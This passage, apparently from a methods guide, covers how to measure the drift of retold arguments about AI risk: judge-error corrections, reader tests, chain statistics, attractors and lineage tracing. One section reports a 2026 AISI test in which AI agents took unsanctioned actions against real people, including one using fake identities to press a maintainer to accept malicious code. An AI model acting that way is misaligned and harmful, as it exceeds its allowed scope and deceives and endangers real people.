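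Pooling the two sides and using the average sensitivity of 80% for both would give corrected figures of 57% and 43%, widening the false gap from 10 points to 14. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found the same problem in real data. On a set of biology questions, one model was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than another. A judge's raw verdicts put the more accurate model 12.7 points behind, and a correction that used the same error rates for both models put it 33 points behind.

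Fiedler recommends reporting the denominator of the formula, q₀ + q₁ − 1, for each group. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that is no better than chance. In the example above, it is 0.8 for the risk argument and 0.6 for the skeptical one. The shared correction can create a false gap even when the values are similar. On mathematics questions, where the two models were almost equally accurate and their values were not clearly different, the false gap was 6 to 9 points. Several of the predictions about AI arguments also put the true difference between the sides near zero, so a small error could change the conclusion.

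Separate corrections have a cost, because the error rates themselves come from a limited human sample. When the judge has coded so many retellings that they add no further uncertainty, the variance of the corrected figure is roughly:

[(1 − θ)² × q₀(1 − q₀) ÷ m₀ + θ² × q₁(1 − q₁) ÷ m₁] ÷ (q₀ + q₁ − 1)²

m₁ is the number of human-coded units that were kept, and m₀ is the number that were not. With 100 of each per side, the 95% margin of error is about 5 percentage points for the risk argument, 9 for the skeptical one and 10 for the gap between them. The margin for the gap would also be about 10 points if the researcher ignored the judge and used only the 200 human codes for each side, so in this example the judge doesn't make the main comparison more precise. Units from the same retelling tend to resemble one another, so the real margins would be wider.

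A judge is worth using only if it improves on the human codes alone. When half the units are really kept and the judge's sensitivity equals its specificity, both must exceed about 85% for that to happen. Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on people's preferences between chatbot answers. None met their standard, though a fairly small model did on another benchmark.

Fiedler generally got better results from a different correction, which starts with the human codes and uses the judge to adjust them:

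θ = H + λ(P − P′)

H is the share of units that people marked as kept in the sample, P′ is the judge's share in the same sample, and P is the judge's share across all the retellings. The weight λ shrinks towards zero as the judge becomes less accurate. If H is 52%, P′ is 42%, P is 40% and λ is 0.6, the estimate is 50.8%. This correction is a good choice when the human sample is selected at random from the study's retellings. If the sample comes from a pilot in which retellers kept more or fewer units, Lee and colleagues show that the first correction is safer, as long as the judge makes the same kinds of error in both sets.

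### What listeners believed about retold forecasts

Even perfect coding would show only what is in the text. A retelling can keep the word "probably" and still leave readers thinking the author was certain. Graeber and colleagues measured this kind of loss in experiments with more than 5,000 participants.

In the main experiment, 540 people retold economic forecasts and 1,510 others listened. The researchers independently varied each forecast's "level" (whether the forecaster expected growth in house prices or revenue to go up or down) and its "reliability" (how much reason listeners had to trust it). Some recordings differed only in words such as "definitely" and "possibly" and in statements of confidence. Others also differed in the speaker's credentials, sources and fluency.

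Each listener heard either an original forecast or a retelling of it. They then answered two questions about the original forecaster: what did this person predict, and how likely was the prediction to be roughly correct? The researchers compared how far a change in the original forecast shifted the answers in each group:

loss = 100 × (shift among listeners to originals − shift among listeners to retellings) ÷ shift among listeners to originals

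| Change in the original forecast | Shift with originals | Shift with retellings | Reported loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| From a low to a high level | 1.37 standard deviations | 0.88 | 34% |
| From weak to strong reliability | 1.18 standard deviations | 0.12 | 91% |

These are the losses of about a third and about 90% mentioned earlier. The rounded shifts in the table give 36% and 90%.

Retelling made reliable forecasts seem less reliable than they were and unreliable ones seem more reliable, by about the same amount, so forecasts didn't seem more reliable on average. The sweetener texts moved toward the middle in a similar way. Reliable originals changed listeners' economic expectations about twice as much as unreliable ones did, but retellings of the two had almost the same influence.

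Counting words would have missed much of this loss. Graeber and colleagues found that 71% of the information about reliability had disappeared even in messages that GPT-4 and both human coders agreed mentioned it. One reason is that retellers often kept one sign of reliability and dropped several others.

Stating confidence as a number didn't solve the problem either. In another experiment, the forecasters said they were 10% or more than 90% confident. About half of the retellings now mentioned reliability, compared with roughly a third before, but only a quarter passed on the number. Retellings still lost 89% of the reliability information, while the loss of information about the level fell to 13%. This suggests that giving a probability of catastrophe may not protect an AI argument from distortion, although the probability of an event is not quite the same as confidence in a forecast.

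The reminder closed the gap between the two kinds of loss, but retellers who received it lost more information about the level. In an earlier experiment with the same bonus but no reminder, retellers lost 40% of the information about the level and 65% of the information about reliability. Those who had to confirm before each recording that they should cover both, and then saw a reminder in large red type, lost 53% and 39%. People who spent more of their message on how sure the forecaster was may have conveyed less of the forecast itself. An editor who asks journalists to mention an AI researcher's doubts should check that the researcher's conclusion still comes across.

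### A reader test for AI arguments

The same design would work for the matched pair of AI arguments. The researcher needs four source texts, with each argument in a sure and an unsure version. The simplest change is a final sentence: "I am very sure of this judgment" or "I am very unsure of this judgment". People retell the texts as before. New readers then see either one source text or one retelling and answer the same questions about the original author:

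- According to the author, how likely is advanced AI to take control of the future away from humanity, from 0% to 100%?
- How sure is the author of that judgment, from 0 (just guessing) to 100 (completely sure)?

Questions about the size of the risk and the author's certainty have to be separate because an author can be very sure that a risk is small, or very unsure about a risk that seems large. Both questions should refer to the original author, since a reteller may sound confident while describing someone else's doubts. Asking every reader about the chance of an AI takeover, whichever argument they read, puts the answers for both sides on one scale.

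Here are some invented results:

| Question | Source texts compared | Average answers from source readers | Average answers from retelling readers | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of an AI takeover | Risk and skeptical | 75 and 20 | 70 and 26 | 20% |
| Author's confidence | Sure and unsure risk texts | 85 and 35 | 68 and 53 | 70% |
| Author's confidence | Sure and unsure skeptical texts | 85 and 35 | 63 and 58 | 90% |

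In the first row, the gap between the two arguments shrinks by 20%, from 55 points to 44. Readers of the retellings still know roughly what each author concluded, but they know much less about how sure each author was. This loss is greater for the skeptical argument.

A third question can test whether a condition survived the retelling. Readers of the risk argument could say whether the author would still expect a takeover if developers found a dependable test for an AI system's goals. Readers of the skeptical argument could say whether the author would still expect people to keep control if firms adopted AI much faster than earlier technologies. "The text doesn't say" should be one of the options. Someone who chooses "yes, just as strongly" has come away with a claim the author didn't make.

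Readers may also judge an author's confidence by what they already think of people who do or don't worry about AI. To measure this, another group should see only a conclusion, such as "Someone has argued that advanced AI will take control of the future", and guess how sure the author is. In the invented results, readers of the retold skeptical argument rated the sure author's confidence at 63 and the unsure author's at 58. If a group shown only the skeptical conclusion guessed about 60, readers would have learned almost nothing about the author's confidence from the retellings.

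## Analysing chains and deciding how many to run

A chain study produces many scored retellings but far fewer independent observations. If the second person in a chain drops a condition from the risk argument, the people after them never see it, so their retellings will probably lack it too. One chance omission can therefore appear several times in the data and look like a pattern.

### Counting the evidence

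Jagiello and Hills's forked design produced 14 chains with 11 messages each, or 154 messages. Suppose, for illustration, that the scores of two messages from the same chain have an average correlation of 0.4. The design effect is the factor by which this correlation inflates the variance of an average:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ = 1 + 10 × 0.4 = 5

Here m is the number of messages per chain and ρ is the correlation. For a comparison between chains, such as those about nuclear energy and those about food additives, the 154 messages carry about as much information as 31 independent ones (154 ÷ 5).

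An analysis that treats all 154 as independent gives a standard error that is too small by a factor of √5, or about 2.2. If the two topics didn't differ, it would produce a "significant" difference about 38% of the time instead of 5%.

Making the chains longer adds little information. With 22 messages in each of the 14 chains and the same correlation, the design effect rises to 9.4, so the 308 messages are equivalent to 33 independent ones. Running 28 chains of 11 messages also produces 308 messages, but these are equivalent to 62 independent ones.

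The design effect is different for changes within a chain, such as the change from the first retelling to the fifth. Correlation can make these comparisons more precise, because whatever is peculiar to the chain partly cancels out. But seven chains still give only seven independent estimates of the change. The simplest sound analysis reduces each chain to one number, such as the change in strength from the source text to the fifth retelling, and compares the averages for the two sides.

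### A model with chains and source texts

A mixed model uses every retelling without pretending that they are independent. It estimates average patterns, called fixed effects, and allows individual chains and texts to depart from them through random effects:

yᵢⱼₜ = β₀ + β₁t + β₂Sⱼ + β₃tSⱼ + (aⱼ + bⱼt) + (cᵢⱼ + dᵢⱼt) + eᵢⱼₜ

- y is the change in strength between source text j and the retelling at step t of chain i.
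- S is 1 for a risk argument and 0 for a skeptical one.
- β₁ is the change per step for skeptical arguments, and β₃, the interaction, is how much that rate differs for risk arguments.
- a and b give each source text its own level and rate of change, and c and d do the same for each chain.
- e is whatever variation remains.

In the R package lme4, the formula for this model is `change ~ step * side + (step | text) + (step | chain)`, where every chain has its own label.

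The main contrast, D, is β₂ + nβ₃ after n steps. If β₂ is 0.5 and β₃ is 0.15, D is 1.25 after five steps. Looking only at the interaction, β₃, can miss a difference between the two kinds of argument. If risk arguments gain a point at the first retelling and nothing afterwards, while skeptical arguments never change, β₃ is 0 but D is 1. This could easily happen, since several chain studies have found most of the change at the first step. A straight line may fit such data badly, and then the researcher should estimate a separate average for each step.

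Derex and Brand, in *Studying long-term evolutionary processes over short time scales*, describe an experiment by Morgan and colleagues that used a similar model. Each person in a chain learned from the previous person how to make stone flakes, under one of five conditions that ranged from seeing only the finished flakes to spoken teaching. The researchers measured 6,214 pieces of flint. Their model included the condition, the position in the chain, the interaction between them, and a random effect for each repeat of the experiment. It also included the starting mass of each person's stone, because a bigger stone can yield more flakes.

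When the outcome is whether a retelling keeps a unit, the researcher can use a logistic version of the model, which predicts the probability that the unit is kept. This version should also include a random effect for each unit, since some units are easier to keep than others.

### Why two source texts are not enough

Suppose a researcher runs 1,000 chains from one risk argument and 1,000 from one skeptical argument. The risk argument gains more strength, and the margin of error is tiny. The difference could come from the side each argument takes, or from an awkward sentence in one of them. No statistical model can separate these explanations, because each side is represented by only one text.

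Here are invented values of D for six matched pairs of arguments:

| Pair | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 1.3 | 0.2 | −0.4 | 0.9 | 1.1 | −0.1 |

Researchers who studied only the first pair would conclude that retelling strongly favors risk arguments, while those who studied only the third would conclude the opposite. The average across all six pairs is 0.5, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.2 to 1.2. Running more chains from the same six pairs would narrow this interval only slightly, because most of the uncertainty comes from differences between the pairs.

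The confidence intervals for the library story in *Lost Before Translation* have the same limit, because Ghafouri and Ferrara calculated them from 100 runs of that one story.

A finding about one risk argument may not apply to others. Research on toolmaking has had a similar problem. Morgan and colleagues found that teaching, especially spoken teaching, helped people make stone flakes, but according to Derex and Brand, similar studies with other types of tool haven't consistently replicated the benefit.

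Perez and colleagues divided their chains better among texts, using 20 initial texts and only five chains per text for each combination of model and instruction. The texts were scientific abstracts, news articles and social media comments. They then repeated the experiment for one model with 100 texts, and 23 of the 24 estimates were close to the original ones.

### How fast units disappear

If retellers keep 90% of the units they receive at every step, the share left after t steps is 0.9ᵗ. After eight steps this is 0.43, so a ten-unit argument would have about four units left. The calculation assumes a constant rate, which the researcher should check by working out retention separately for each step:

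retention at step t = units present at steps t − 1 and t ÷ units present at step t − 1

If the rate of loss is constant, these figures should be about equal. They can't have been equal in *Lost Before Translation*, because the library story lost most of its items in the first 20 steps. A constant rate that left 34% of the items after 100 steps would have left 81% after 20. Extrapolating from the first 20 steps is also inaccurate, because it predicts that fewer than one of the 26 items would survive all 100 steps, and 8.8 did.

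The share of units retained at each step can rise along a chain even if no unit becomes more likely to survive. Suppose a set of source texts contains 50 durable units, each with a 99% chance of surviving a step, and 50 fragile ones, each with a 60% chance.

| Step | Durable units left | Fragile units left | Retention at this step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49.5 | 30.0 | 80% |
| 2 | 49.0 | 18.0 | 84% |
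| 3 | 48.5 | 10.8 | 89% |
| 4 | 48.0 | 6.5 | 92% |
| 5 | 47.5 | 3.9 | 94% |

The trend in the last column appears because most of the fragile units had already gone, not because later retellers were more careful. The same effect probably explains much of the plateau in the library chains, where percentages and quotations disappeared almost at once, while vote counts, dates and people's names had half-lives of 7 to 57 steps. This is another reason to report a separate rate for each type of unit.

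Returning units can also create a plateau. If, at each retelling, each unit present has a 10% chance of disappearing and each missing unit has a 5% chance of returning, the share present settles at one third. The researcher should report how many units return, and count the units that have never been lost separately from all those present.

To test whether the retention rate is constant, the researcher can compare a model with one rate for all steps to a model with a separate rate for each step. Units in the same chain often disappear together, as when someone drops a whole sentence, so a test that treats them as independent will understate the uncertainty. A bootstrap avoids this by drawing whole chains at random, with replacement, and recalculating the rates thousands of times. Estimates for late steps will still be uncertain because few units remain. If 20 chains start with ten units each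 and lose 35% per step, only about 23 of the 200 units are left after five steps.

It is useful to predict retention at the later steps of a chain from retention at the first, before measuring the later steps, and then look for where the prediction fails. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) took a similar approach with a series of simple language models, each trained on text that included the previous one's output. It counted how many rare words survived and compared the results with a constant rate of loss and with the loss expected from random sampling alone. If words disappeared faster than sampling alone would remove them, the models would be causing additional loss. If they disappeared more slowly, something would be restoring them.

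### Finding an attractor

Perez and colleagues devised a simple way to estimate where a chain is heading. They told six language models to rephrase a text, take inspiration from it or continue it, and ran each chain for 50 steps. They scored the texts for toxicity, positivity, reading difficulty and length. For each combination of model, instruction and property, they then fitted a straight line that predicted the final score from the initial one:

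final = I + s × initial

Here I is the intercept and s is the slope. If a new chain began with the final text, the same line would predict where that chain would end. When the slope is between −1 and 1, repeating this leads to a fixed point, a score that the line leaves unchanged:

position = I ÷ (1 − s)

strength = 1 − s

A slope of 1 means that the final texts differ from one another as much as the initial ones did, so there is no attraction. If the slope is 0, every text ends up in the same place.

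Suppose the line for the strength of risk arguments after five steps is:

final = 1.2 + 0.4 × initial

The position is 1.2 ÷ 0.6 = 2.0, and the attractor's strength is 0.6. Each chain removes 60% of the distance between a text and the attractor:

| Initial score | After one chain | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 1.2 | 1.7 | 1.9 |
| 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 7.0 | 4.0 | 2.8 | 2.3 |

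An argument that began at 7.0 would become much weaker, while one that began at 0 would become slightly stronger.

Perez and colleagues found such a fixed point for every combination they tested. Attraction was strongest when models continued a text and weakest when they rephrased it, and toxicity had stronger attractors than the other properties. One initial text was an angry message that began by telling the recipient they were "no friend of mine". It became a loving tribute to a dead friend after 50 rounds of continuing, whereas after 50 rounds of rephrasing the writer was still ending the friendship, though more politely. An AI argument may therefore drift further from the source when models are given an open-ended task, such as explaining it to a friend, than when they are asked to pass it on.

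An older theory gives one reason to expect attractors. Griffiths and Kalish proved in 2007 that a chain converges on its learners' prior expectations if each learner uses Bayes' rule to combine those expectations with the previous learner's output, as *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) explains. In an experiment on how people learn the relationship between two quantities, chains settled on a rising straight line within one to four steps, whatever they started with. By analogy, a chain of AI risk arguments might move towards what retellers already expect such an argument to sound like. Perez and colleagues' method doesn't require this theory, because it only estimates where the scores stop changing.

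The method has several limits:

- **The strength depends on the length of the chain.** A slope of 0.4 over five steps is equivalent to about 0.83 per step if the pull is the same each time. Researchers should compare attractor strengths only for chains of equal length, or convert them first.
- **One line can hide two attractors.** In chains run with two of the Llama models, positivity scores collected around two separate values. A single fixed point could fall between them, where there are few texts.
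- **The fixed point may lie outside the data.** If every source text in the example scored between 4 and 8, an attractor at 2.0 would be an extrapolation.
- **Chains from the same text are not independent.** Each of the study's lines used 100 chains, but these had only 20 different starting points.

To check their estimates, Perez and colleagues refitted the lines using only the first ten steps and judged by eye that the predicted attractors matched the texts at step 50. A stricter test would predict each text's final score and report the average error.

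### How noisy scores imitate an attractor

Errors in the initial scores can produce an apparent attractor even if retelling changes nothing. Some of the source texts with the highest scores are strong, but others scored high because of coders' errors. New coders are unlikely to repeat those errors when they score the retellings, so the highest scores tend to fall. The lowest scores tend to rise for the same reason. Statisticians call this regression to the mean.

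The fitted slope is the true slope multiplied by the reliability of the initial scores:

reliability = true variance ÷ (true variance + error variance) = 3 ÷ 4 = 0.75

The true slope is 1 because nothing changed, so the fitted slope is 0.75. The fitted line is final = 1.25 + 0.75 × initial, which implies an attractor at 5.0 with a strength of 0.25. No such attractor exists, and 5.0 is just the average score of the source texts.

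Noise also distorts estimates of a real attractor. In the earlier example, the same errors would reduce the slope from 0.4 to 0.3 and move the attractor's estimated position from 2.0 to about 2.4, closer to the average of the source texts.

Automatic scores have this problem too. A program that counts positive words always gives the same text the same score, but two texts with an equally positive tone may contain different numbers of those words. Choosing source texts for their extreme scores makes the problem worse, because extreme scores are more likely to contain large errors. Perez and colleagues chose their texts to cover the full range of each score and didn't correct for this. Their results for length are unaffected, since a character count has no such error, but the other attractors could be somewhat weaker than they seem.

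The best remedy is to have many people score each source text, which takes little work because there are few of them. Averaging 20 independent ratings would raise the reliability in the example from 0.75 to 0.98. The exact copies of the source texts hidden among the retellings provide a second check. A line fitted to their scores should have a slope of 1, and any shortfall measures how much of the apparent attraction comes from the scoring.

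### How many chains to run

The number of chains depends on the smallest difference worth detecting and on how much drift varies between texts and between chains. Few published studies can supply those figures for AI arguments, so the researcher needs a pilot. A simulation then shows what different designs could detect:

1. Choose the smallest value of D that would matter, such as 1 point on the 10-point scale.
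2. Use the pilot to estimate how much drift varies between source texts, between chains from the same text and between retellings in the same chain.
3. Generate invented data with that value of D and those amounts of variation. Include dropouts, coding errors and an occasional terrible retelling, since Derex and Brand warn that one person who ignores or misunderstands the previous version can break a chain.
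4. Analyze the invented data with exactly the model planned for the real data, and record whether it detects the difference.
5. Repeat this at least 1,000 times. The share of runs that detect the difference is the statistical power, and researchers usually aim for 80% or 90%.
6. Repeat everything with D set to 0. The analysis should find a difference in about 5% of runs. If it finds one much more often, the model is wrong.
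7. Change the number of texts, chains and steps until the design is good enough.

A formula gives a rough idea of the answer before any simulation:

standard error of D = √[2 × (τ² ÷ K + σ² ÷ KC)]

K is the number of source texts on each side, C is the number of chains per text, τ is the standard deviation of drift between texts, and σ is the standard deviation between chains from the same text. The table shows four ways to use 200 chains, using illustrative values of τ = 0.8 and σ = 1.2.

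| Texts per side | Chains per text | Standard error of D | Chance of detecting a true D of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1.14 | No valid test |
| 5 | 20 | 0.53 | About 40% |
| 10 | 10 | 0.40 | About 65% |
| 20 | 5 | 0.30 | About 90% |

With one text per side, the researcher cannot estimate how much texts differ. They would probably leave that variation out and report a standard error of 0.17, when the real one is nearly seven times as large.

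The last design would need 40 approved source texts and, with five people per chain, 1,000 participants. Matching could reduce both numbers, because comparing texts within pairs removes some of the variation if the two texts in a pair tend to drift in the same way. Rewording one argument 20 times is no substitute for writing 20 different arguments, because the versions would share the same premises and probably the same weak points.

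### When single retellings can replace chains

Researchers can answer many questions about AI arguments without a chain. To find out what journalists do to a paper's argument, for example, they can give the same text to 100 journalists and compare the versions. If each journalist retells only one text, the analysis doesn't have to allow for correlation within chains, though differences between source texts still matter.

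Researchers can also use single retellings to predict what a chain would do. Caldwell, Atkinson and colleagues propose this in *Experimental assessment of capacities for cumulative culture* (2019) for young children and animals, which are difficult to organize into chains. The researcher shows individuals a range of inputs, records how they respond to each one and simulates a chain from the results. Claidière and colleagues had earlier simulated chains from trials in which baboons copied random patterns on touchscreens. The simulated chains developed much like real ones, in which each baboon copied another's response.

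For an AI argument, the researcher could write three versions of a conclusion and have people retell each one. Here are some invented results:

| Version received | Retold with "might" | Retold with "probably will" | Retold with "will" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Might" | 70% | 10% | 20% |
| "Probably will" | 10% | 50% | 40% |
| "Will" | 5% | 5% | 90% |

Starting from "might", 20% of retellings say "will" after one step. To get the figure for the second step, multiply each share by the chance that the next person writes "will":

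0.70 × 0.20 + 0.10 × 0.40 + 0.20 × 0.90 = 0.36

By the fifth step, 62% of hedged conclusions have lost their hedge. A long chain can therefore remove most hedges even though most individual retellers keep them.

This prediction is reliable only under certain conditions:

- **The next change must depend only on the features in the table.** Real retellings that say "will" may also be shorter or have lost a condition, which could affect what the next person writes. It helps to use real retellings as the inputs, as Caldwell and colleagues suggest for their own method.
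- **The inputs must cover everything that a chain could produce.** The table can't predict what happens to a retelling with no conclusion.
- **Nobody should retell several versions of the same argument.** As in a real chain, each person should take part only once. The same language model can retell them all in separate calls.
- **Information must travel in one direction.** The method can't simulate a conversation in which the listener asks questions.

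The best way to check the table is to run a few real chains. If the table predicts 62% and the real chains produce 30%, it leaves out something important.

One retelling isn't enough to support claims about long-term drift. Perez and colleagues found that reading difficulty hardly changed after a single retelling but changed greatly over a chain. For one text, Mistral's first output was less toxic than Llama3-8B's, but by the ninth step Llama's output was much less toxic than Mistral's. Someone who compared only the first retellings would have wrongly expected Mistral to be less toxic at the end of a long chain.

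### What to preregister

A preregistration is a dated public plan filed before the data are collected. It matters in a chain study because there are many possible results to test. With 20 independent tests at the 5% significance level and no real effects, the chance of at least one false positive is 64%. Perez and colleagues tested whether texts at each later step differed from those at the first, which gave 49 p-values for each combination. They argued that no correction was necessary because they drew conclusions from the overall trend. But all 49 tests used the same chains, so a chain that drifted by chance at step 10 could affect every test after it. It is safer to choose one step in advance for the main test.

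The plan for a study of AI arguments should include:

- the source texts, instructions and model versions
- the number of texts, chains and steps, and when to stop recruiting
- the codebook and the rules for bad retellings
- the main outcome, the step at which to measure it and the exact statistical model
- what to do if the software can't fit that model, such as removing the random slopes for chains first and keeping those for texts
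- the smallest value of D that would matter
- which other analyses are exploratory.

*The PIMMUR Principles* registered its review of model simulations in June 2026 and amended the plan once, before screening any papers. The amendment lists five changes, with the reason for each and its likely impact. For example, the search terms were widened because a pilot search had missed papers known to be relevant. A chain study can report changes to its plan in the same format, and should add whether anyone had seen the results when each change was made.

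### Reporting a null result

To conclude that retelling affects the two sides alike, the researcher should check whether the data rule out every difference large enough to matter. A p-value above 0.05 isn't enough. Caldwell and colleagues point out that chain studies can easily miss a real effect because they need so many participants.

An equivalence test checks whether the two sides drift about equally. Suppose the plan states that any D between −0.5 and 0.5 is too small to matter. If the 90% confidence interval for D falls entirely within those limits, the researcher can conclude at the usual 5% level that they do.

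| Estimate of D | 90% confidence interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.2 to 0.4 | The sides drift about equally |
| 0.1 | −0.9 to 1.1 | The study can't tell |
| 0.3 | 0.1 to 0.45 | There is a difference, but it is too small to matter |

A result in *The PIMMUR Principles* shows why the interval is more informative than the p-value. The difference between the neutral prompt and the request for inaccuracy wasn't quite significant. Its coefficient was 0.044, with a 95% interval from about −0.005 to 0.093, which includes zero but lies mostly above it.

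Showing that two sides are equal usually takes more data than finding a difference. With the same illustrative variation as before and five chains per text, a study would need about 64 source texts per side for an 80% chance of establishing equivalence within 0.5 points, or about 16 per side for equivalence within 1 point. A researcher who can't write 64 per side should plan for the wider limit, or say from the start that the study can detect only large differences.

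## Tracing arguments through published text

With published text, unlike in a chain, the researcher has to work out which version each writer read.

A security incident from the summer of 2026 is a good example. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organization, was testing how well AI agents could solve a cybersecurity challenge. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) recounts that AISI's security team saw data leaving a test system on July 28. AISI then reviewed 122 runs of the challenge and found 10 in which an agent had taken unsanctioned action against real people or organizations. Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 such actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In one run, Mythos 5 used fake identities to press the maintainer of a real software project (the person who approves changes) to accept malicious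 code, but the maintainer didn't accept it.

AISI published reports on the incident on August 4 and October 23, and Anthropic published an assessment on the second date. People arguing that AI is risky can point out that a model attacked real people without permission, while skeptics can point out that AISI had deliberately enabled internet access and switched off safeguards, and that it found no evidence of harm.

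### From a source document to a coded sample

1. **Fix the source text and its units.** The researcher chooses one document, saves a copy and lists its units before reading any retellings. AISI's August and October reports contain different facts, so "the AISI report" is too vague.
2. **Choose the outlets and dates.** The same list of newspapers, blogs and platforms should serve for risk and skeptical arguments. A researcher who picks the dates after seeing a striking headline will tend to pick the week that contains it.
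3. **Retrieve candidate retellings.** This takes four searches: for quotations from the source, links to it, formal citations of it and paraphrases.
4. **Remove duplicates.** Lagonsin (2026), in *UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions*, reported the incident for IT Brief UK. Lagonsin's story also appeared on SecurityBrief UK, and counting it twice would give one writer's choices double weight.
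5. **Establish lineage.** For each text, the researcher records which earlier version the writer probably used and how good the evidence is.
6. **Code a random sample.** Coders apply the same codebook as for the chains to equal numbers of texts from each side.

A study that searched only for quotations would overestimate fidelity, because texts that quote the source have kept at least one passage intact. Paraphrase searches find looser retellings, but they usually depend on similarity scores, which can be badly wrong. Wright, Pei and colleagues (2022), in *Modeling Information Change in Science Communication with Semantically Matched Paraphrases*, give an example from a study of antisocial behavior. A sentence from that study and one from a news story had a similarity score of only 0.38, although people rated the information in them as nearly the same. Another pair scored 0.88, but people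 rated the findings as completely different. It is safer to set a low similarity cutoff and have a person reject the false matches.

Comparing two searches gives a rough estimate of how many retellings both missed. Suppose a quotation search finds 60 texts, a link search finds 50, and 30 texts appear in both. The link search found half of the texts that the quotation search found. If it also found half of all retellings, there are 100 in total. The two searches together found 80, so they missed 20. The true total is probably higher, because writers who quote a source are also more likely to link to it.

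### Grades of lineage evidence

| Grade | What the text contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Linked | A link to or citation of the earlier version, with matching content | Bot Mutiny links to both AISI reports and to Anthropic's assessment |
| Copied | A long shared passage, or a detail or mistake found in only one earlier version | An article repeats a figure that only Anthropic published |
| Named | The name of the author or report, but no link or distinctive detail | "A UK government institute found that..." |
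| Timed | Matching content soon after the earlier version, with no mention of it | A post on August 5 about an AI that attacked a software project |
| Similar | Matching content only | A column arguing that AI agents could attack real people |

*Multi-Level Modeling of Quotation Families Morphogenesis* (2012) separates changes to a single word from larger rewrites of a quotation. Both can leave enough of the original to count as copied, but a one-word change can change an argument more than a larger rewrite does, as when "might" becomes "will".

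Strict rules for deciding who copied whom leave little data. *Socio-semantic dynamics in a blog network* (2009) counted a web address as passing from one blog to another only if the second blog posted it later and linked to the first. In *Memes Online*, Simmons, Adamic and Adar (2011) applied a similar rule to quotations in blogs and news stories from August 2008 to April 2009. They kept only posts that linked to another post in the same group of similar quotations, which left 3% of the mentions. When they kept everything within about two days of each group's busiest 24 hours, 46% remained, but with much weaker evidence of who had copied whom.

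The data came from MemeTracker, which Leskovec, Backstrom and Kleinberg (2009) describe in *Meme-tracking and the dynamics of the news cycle*. They followed short phrases through 90 million articles from 1.6 million sites and found that attention to a phrase typically peaked in blogs 2.5 hours after it peaked in the news. A study that relies on timing therefore needs the hour of publication as well as the date.

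Lerique and Roth (2016), in *The semantic drift of quotations in blogspace*, show how to study changes to a quotation when its source is uncertain. They used the same data to study cases in which a writer replaced one word of a quotation, as when "this crisis did not develop overnight" became "this problem did not develop overnight". The data didn't include which version each writer had copied, so Lerique and Roth had to infer it. One of their rules treated the most common version from the previous day as the source if it differed by a single word. Other rules allowed less common versions or a longer period. Their results held under all 16 combinations of rules they tried, and the main combination gave 6,177 usable substitutions. Writers tended to replace words that are hard to remember with easier ones, which is what an attractor would produce.

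A study of AI arguments can do the same. The main analysis should use only linked and copied texts, and a second analysis should add the named and timed ones. If the direction of drift differs between the two, the result depends on guesses about which texts came from which. Texts that are merely similar can show how common a claim is, but not that anyone changed it.

### Copies of the source and copies of copies

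Shared mistakes are good evidence that writers copied one another. In August 2008, Barack Obama said that John McCain wouldn't "even follow him to the cave where he lives", referring to Osama bin Laden. Simmons and colleagues found that 75% of the versions in circulation, and 84% of all mentions, had the wrong wording, such as "go to the cave". It's unlikely that so many people misheard the speech in the same way. Most had probably copied someone else's mistake, which seems to have started with people blogging during the speech.

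Simmons and colleagues also compared these quotations with a set in which everyone had used the same source. They collected 8,091 blog posts about 125 *New York Times* articles and removed the few posts that cited one another. Quotations in the MemeTracker data grew longer until attention peaked and then shortened, while those in the *New York Times* data only shortened, and by less. They concluded that repeated copying explains most of the pattern in the MemeTracker data. This explanation is plausible, but the two sets also differed in subject and in how the researchers grouped the quotations.

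For an AI argument, the researcher can divide the linked texts into those that cite the source and those that cite only another retelling. Suppose the source has ten units, and these are the averages:

| | Texts that cite the source | Texts that cite a news story |
|---|---|---|
| Units in the version cited | 10 | 6 |
| Units kept | 5.5 | 4 |
| Share of the cited version kept | 55% | 67% |
| Fidelity to the source | 0.55 | 0.40 |

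In this invented example, the writers who used a news story kept more of what they read but ended up further from the source, because most of the changes were already in the news story.

Writers who look up the original may be more careful or have more time, so the comparison isn't a fair experiment. The researcher should compare texts of similar length, date and type of outlet. It also helps to look for units that appear in a text but not in the story it cites. Someone who cites only a news story but includes an AISI finding missing from that story must have had another source.

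Simmons and colleagues found that blogs were more likely than mainstream news sites to copy a quotation exactly. News sites more often shortened or extended quotations, while blogs that made a change were somewhat more likely to alter the words. Writers also changed quotations from frequently cited sources more often. If that holds for arguments, each side's best-known statements may circulate in the most versions.

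### Claims that harden through citation

Academic papers make lineage easier to trace, because their authors have to cite sources. Greenberg (2009), in *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, studied the claim that β amyloid, a protein involved in Alzheimer's disease, also accumulates in and injures the muscles of people with a disease called inclusion body myositis. Greenberg collected 242 papers that discussed the claim, recorded what each one said about it, and checked 675 citations against the papers they pointed to. Several kinds of distortion appeared:

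- **Ignoring contrary evidence.** Four papers with supporting data received 94% of the citations to original data. Six papers whose data weakened the claim received 6%.
- **Changing the meaning.** One paper had found no β amyloid or related protein in three of five patients, and only a few affected fibers in the other two. Three later papers cited it in support of the claim.
- **Turning a hypothesis into a fact.** One paper suggested that deposits of the protein "may represent early changes". A later paper cited it for the flat statement that they appear before other damage.
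- **Citing papers that don't contain the claim.** Of 37 citations for the idea that the protein accumulates early, nine led to papers that didn't discuss the timing.

The last of these is a reason to read the cited document even when a text is graded "linked". A link shows which source the writer wanted to credit, but the writer may have worked from a different one.

Greenberg also counted 220,553 chains of citation supporting the claim. The total is so large partly because each new paper can add many chains by citing papers that already have a lot of them. The three citations that changed a paper's meaning led to 7,848 chains. Counting individual citations is therefore a better way to measure how often writers distort a claim.

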